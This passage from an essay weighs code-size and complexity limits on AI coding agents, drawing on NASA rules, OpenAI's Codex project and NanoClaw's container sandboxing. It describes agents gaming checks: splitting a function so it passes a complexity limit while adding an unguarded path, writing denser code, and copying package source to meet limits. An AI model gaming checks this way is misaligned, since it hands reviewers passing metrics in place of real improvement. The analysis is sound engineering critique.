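Up-to-date packages are usually safer. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues, although teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too. But always requiring the latest version can be unsafe. During the ChainDrop attack in August 2026, the latest release of keyv contained malware for about 100 minutes. If an agent had asked for the previous, safe version in that time, YUL would have blocked the request and recommended the infected release.

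Some teams guard against this with a cooldown, a wait of several days before they accept a new release. The wait also delays fixes, but fixes in the study by Prana and colleagues already took 99 to 145 days on average, so another week would have added only 5% to 7%. A sensible gate could require the newest release that is at least a week old, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

Compatibility is another reason to use an older version. One task asked for a Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, a very old version. Without YUL, both agents usually chose an old version of Kotlin, and DeepSeek found one by building the project with older and older releases. With YUL, all 30 of DeepSeek's runs with Java packages ended on the latest release, apparently including those for this project. Sharma and colleagues count such a run as a success whether or not the program still works on Java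 7.

A gate could instead block only versions with known vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues describe a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that does this. It also rejects misspelled, nonexistent and untrusted packages, and it caught 10 of 11 simulated attacks. The hook would have let an agent keep the older Kotlin or the safe version of keyv, as long as that version had no known vulnerability.

### Passing a complexity check without simplifying anything

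It is harder to write a good gate for simplicity than for package versions, because no registry lists the simplest way to write a function. Suppose a team sets a limit of 5 on cyclomatic complexity. The ten-line function that decides whether a user may open a file scores 6, so an agent has to change it. It might cut the function in two after the first test:

```python
def can_open(user, file):
    if user.suspended:
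        return False
    return can_open_part_two(user, file)

def can_open_part_two(user, file):
    readers = file.readers
    if user.is_admin or file.public:
        return True
    for group in user.groups:
        if group in readers:
            return True
    return False
```

The two functions score 2 and 5, so the change passes. But total complexity rose from 6 to 7 and the line count from 10 to 12, while total cognitive complexity stayed at 6. The split also created a second function that doesn't check whether the user is suspended, so if an agent later calls it directly, suspended users will be able to open public files.

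A better split would move only the loop into a function called "shares_group", whose purpose makes sense by itself. The two functions would then score 4 and 3, which also adds up to 7. A limit on each function would allow both splits and a limit on total complexity would reject both, so someone has to read the code to see which split helps.

Other limits have similar loopholes. An agent can meet a limit on total lines by writing denser code, or a limit on lines per file by adding files. It can meet a limit on packages by copying their source code into the project, as the agent that removed Flask's dependencies sometimes did.

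A project can also limit how many changes it accepts. *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post from February 2026, mentions that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. It compares this with Pi, another open-source project, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. This rule reliably reduces the amount of code to read, and contributors can't get around it by splitting a function into smaller ones. But Pi also turns away good changes from newcomers.

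### Rules for spacecraft, cars and medical devices

Engineers who write safety-critical software have used limits like these for decades. In 2006, Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* proposed ten rules for C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Holzmann thought most coding standards had little effect because they contained more than a hundred rules, few of which a tool could check. He kept his own list short enough to remember and wanted tools to be able to check compliance.

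Holzmann limits functions to about 60 lines, or one printed page. The limit assumes a standard format with one line per statement, so putting several statements on one line doesn't get around it.

Several of the other rules let tools prove properties of the code. A function may not call itself, directly or through other functions, and every loop must have a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Together, these two rules let a tool prove that code which should finish always does. The program also may not request more memory after startup, which makes it easier to show that the program will never run out of memory.

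Some of the ten rules make code longer. Functions must contain an average of at least two assertions, which are checks for conditions that should never occur. They must also check the validity of their inputs and the results of the functions they call. Holzmann anticipated that programmers might add meaningless assertions to reach the required number, so an assertion doesn't count if a tool can prove that it will never fail. An agent told only to write less code might remove the checks that these rules require.

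NASA's *SWE-220*, which first appeared in revision D of the agency's software engineering requirements, requires every safety-critical component to have "a cyclomatic complexity value of 15 or lower". If a component exceeds the limit, the project manager or a technical authority must review it and give reasons for any waiver. The limit doesn't apply to the rest of a project's software. JPL's coding standard for C, which cites Holzmann's rules, is also mainly for mission-critical flight software.

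NASA adds that two international standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62304 for medical devices, require coding guidelines that enforce low complexity. As NASA describes them, the standards don't require a particular complexity score.

There is little evidence that such limits prevent faults. Holzmann reports "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL but gives no figures. NASA relies on studies in which complex functions had more defects, and suggests the link is especially clear when researchers control for size. But in the studies of vulnerabilities and faults described earlier, most of the effect of complexity disappeared once researchers controlled for size. Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that forcing a function's complexity down from 20 to 15 removes any faults.

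NASA's argument about testing is stronger. A function with a complexity of 15 needs at least 15 tests to cover its independent paths, so a limit stops any one function from needing more. But NASA also tells programmers to split modules that exceed the limit. Splitting doesn't reduce the total number of tests, and it makes testing easier only if a tester can check each half separately.

### A million lines with a fixed structure

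Lopopolo's team at OpenAI tried to control the architecture of a whole product. In late August 2025, three engineers started building an internal product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and decided that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, the project had about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

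The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. This rule cuts the maximum number of one-way links between layers from 30 (6 × 5) to 15 and prevents two layers from depending on each other. Services that every area needs, such as user authentication, come in through a single interface. This should make access control easier to review, because there are fewer places to look for a missing check.

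Automatic checks enforce the layers, naming rules and limits on file size. When a check fails, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem. Otherwise, the agents can write the code in any way, including ways people wouldn't choose. They could still fill the shared utilities module with unrelated code without breaking the layer rule, because that module sits outside the layers.

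The fixed structure didn't keep the code tidy by itself, because Codex copied the project's existing patterns, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, which comes to about $2,400 a week for three people at $100 an hour. They then wrote their preferences down as rules, and agents now regularly look for violations and submit small fixes. A person can review most of these in under a minute.

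The structure also didn't make the code small enough for the engineers to read in full. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, at about 670 lines each (a million lines over 1,500 pull requests). Reading all of that at 200 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly 12 hours a day. The team made human review optional and left most reviews to other agents. It also kept few checks that can block a merge, because it found that waiting delayed work more than fixing mistakes later.

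In terms of the cost model, the team gave up most human reading and relied on the architecture, tests and AI reviewers to limit the damage. Lopopolo estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. He doesn't report the number of faults or compare the product with one built without fixed layers. OpenAI also sells the agent he describes. He acknowledges that the team doesn't know how well the architecture will hold up over several years. For software used inside one company, it may be reasonable to rely on correcting faults easily later, but later corrections can't undo the theft of customers' data.

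### An assistant small enough to audit

OpenClaw connects AI agents to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack and lets them act for the user around the clock. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it had more than 80,000 commits by late August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Cohen used OpenClaw for his own business, became alarmed by its security, and built NanoClaw as an alternative whose code one person could read.

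NanoClaw's stated size has grown since then, but the time its supporters say an audit takes has hardly changed.

| Source | Lines of code | Claimed time | Time at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, February 2026 | About 500 (core logic) | 8 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Cohen, 28 February 2026 | About 3,000 | An afternoon | 15 hours |
| NanoClaw's website, October 2026 | About 29,300 | An afternoon | 147 hours |
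| OpenClaw, on the same website | 434,453 | 1–2 weeks | 2,172 hours |

The eight-minute figure in VentureBeat's launch article applied to a person or a second AI. The article disclosed that the Cohen family's public relations firm often works with companies that VentureBeat covers. The larger February figure comes from *Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026), in which Cohen promised to accept only bug fixes, security fixes and simplifications into the core. The counts may cover different files, so the code may not have grown tenfold by October. But nobody can read 29,300 lines carefully in an afternoon. NanoClaw's website now describes this as the time needed to "understand" the code, which could mean following a message through the system rather than checking every line.

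OpenClaw's size is also uncertain. The figure of 434,453 lines comes from a competitor's table, while Brakalo puts it at almost a million in *How OpenClaw Scaled to 1M Lines Of Vibe Code In 3 Months*. Even at the lower figure, OpenClaw is about 15 times as large as NanoClaw, and reading it all once would cost about $217,000, compared with about $14,700 for NanoClaw.

Some of that difference isn't a real reduction in code. Cohen keeps NanoClaw small partly by relying on Anthropic's agent software, which manages conversations and memory but isn't included in the count. NanoClaw also leaves out most connections to other services. To add one, the user has a coding agent merge it into their copy of NanoClaw, following instructions and a working example. Users avoid code they don't need, but their copies differ. An auditor can check the shared core once for everybody, but each user has to check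 the code an agent added to their copy. Cohen criticises OpenClaw on the grounds that open-source security depends on many people reviewing the same code, but his own approach weakens that protection for the added code.

NanoClaw's main protection comes from its architecture. Each agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment where it can reach only the folders the user has shared. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that passwords and access keys stay outside the container. When an agent requests the user's email, a separate program adds the password after the request leaves the container. The user can let the agent read email freely but require approval before it sends or deletes anything. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse its permissions but can't steal the password.

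This works much like the small kernel that Anderson's panel proposed in 1972. The agent can write any amount of messy code inside its container without gaining more access. Only the code that sets up the containers, passes messages and adds passwords has to be right, so a low line count helps most there. NanoClaw's total line count doesn't show how large that part is, and some of it belongs to other products, such as Docker, which provides the containers.

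OpenClaw has since shrunk too, partly because attacks on npm packages worried its developers. Between February and late May 2026, it cut the number of packages in a fresh installation from 645 to 300, mainly by moving optional features into plugins. If each package has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is compromised falls from 48% to 26%. Installing the plugins brings back some of those packages and some of the risk.

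The reduction disrupted several releases in April. Features were only partly separated from the core, and OpenClaw apologised for slow performance, failing chat connections and installations that got stuck trying to repair their own packages. Steinberger wrote that he had underestimated how hard the change would be. Keeping optional features separate from the start probably takes much less work than moving them out of a program that people already depend on.

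### Limits everywhere or only on critical code

The best argument for applying the same limits to every file is that agents spread whatever patterns they find. At OpenAI, Codex copied poor patterns from one part of the project to others, so messy code in an unimportant part could end up in an important one. Running an automatic check on every file takes almost no effort, and nobody has to decide which files matter.

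People are bad at guessing which files matter, too. While looking through OpenClaw's logs, Cohen found that it had saved every message from all his WhatsApp groups as readable text on his computer, although he had connected it to only one group. A team listing its security-critical code would probably include login and payments but might well forget a function that saves messages. Similarly, the ChainDrop attack started in a data-storage package.

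Applying the same complexity limit to every function takes up a lot of reviewers' time when people have to check the rewritten code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 300 exceed the limit and 15 of those are security-critical. An agent can rewrite all 300 for little money, but a person needs an hour to check each one. That adds up to 300 hours of review, with only 15 spent on security-critical code.

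| | Critical code only | All code |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to rewrite | 15 | 300 |
| Cost of checking them | $1,500 | $30,000 |

If an ordinary missed fault costs $2,000, the extra $28,500 pays off only if the other 285 rewrites prevent more than 14 such faults, or about one for every 20 functions. That seems optimistic, because complexity predicts little once size is held constant, and an agent can easily split a function without improving it. In critical code, where a fault might cost $100,000, the $1,500 pays off if the rewrites have at least a 1.5% chance of preventing one. A team can avoid most of the expense of a uniform limit by applying it only to new functions, which also leaves old, well-tested code alone.

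Supporters of stricter rules for critical code can cite NASA's practice and the shortage of reviewers' time. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which draws on a design study with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, agrees with Osmani that review effort should depend on risk. An article on Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's project, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that controls on agents should direct people's input to where it matters most. Neither source measures whether focusing people's attention in this way prevents more faults.

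On this evidence, a team should probably apply easily enforced rules about structure everywhere, such as which modules may depend on which others, and apply strict limits on complexity only to critical code. A person should probably also read every function that an agent splits to meet those limits. This approach works only if the architecture prevents the rest of the program from accessing what the critical code protects. According to NanoClaw, everything in OpenClaw runs in a single process with shared memory. In a program like that, a fault in almost any function could expose the user's passwords, so nearly all of the code would count as critical.
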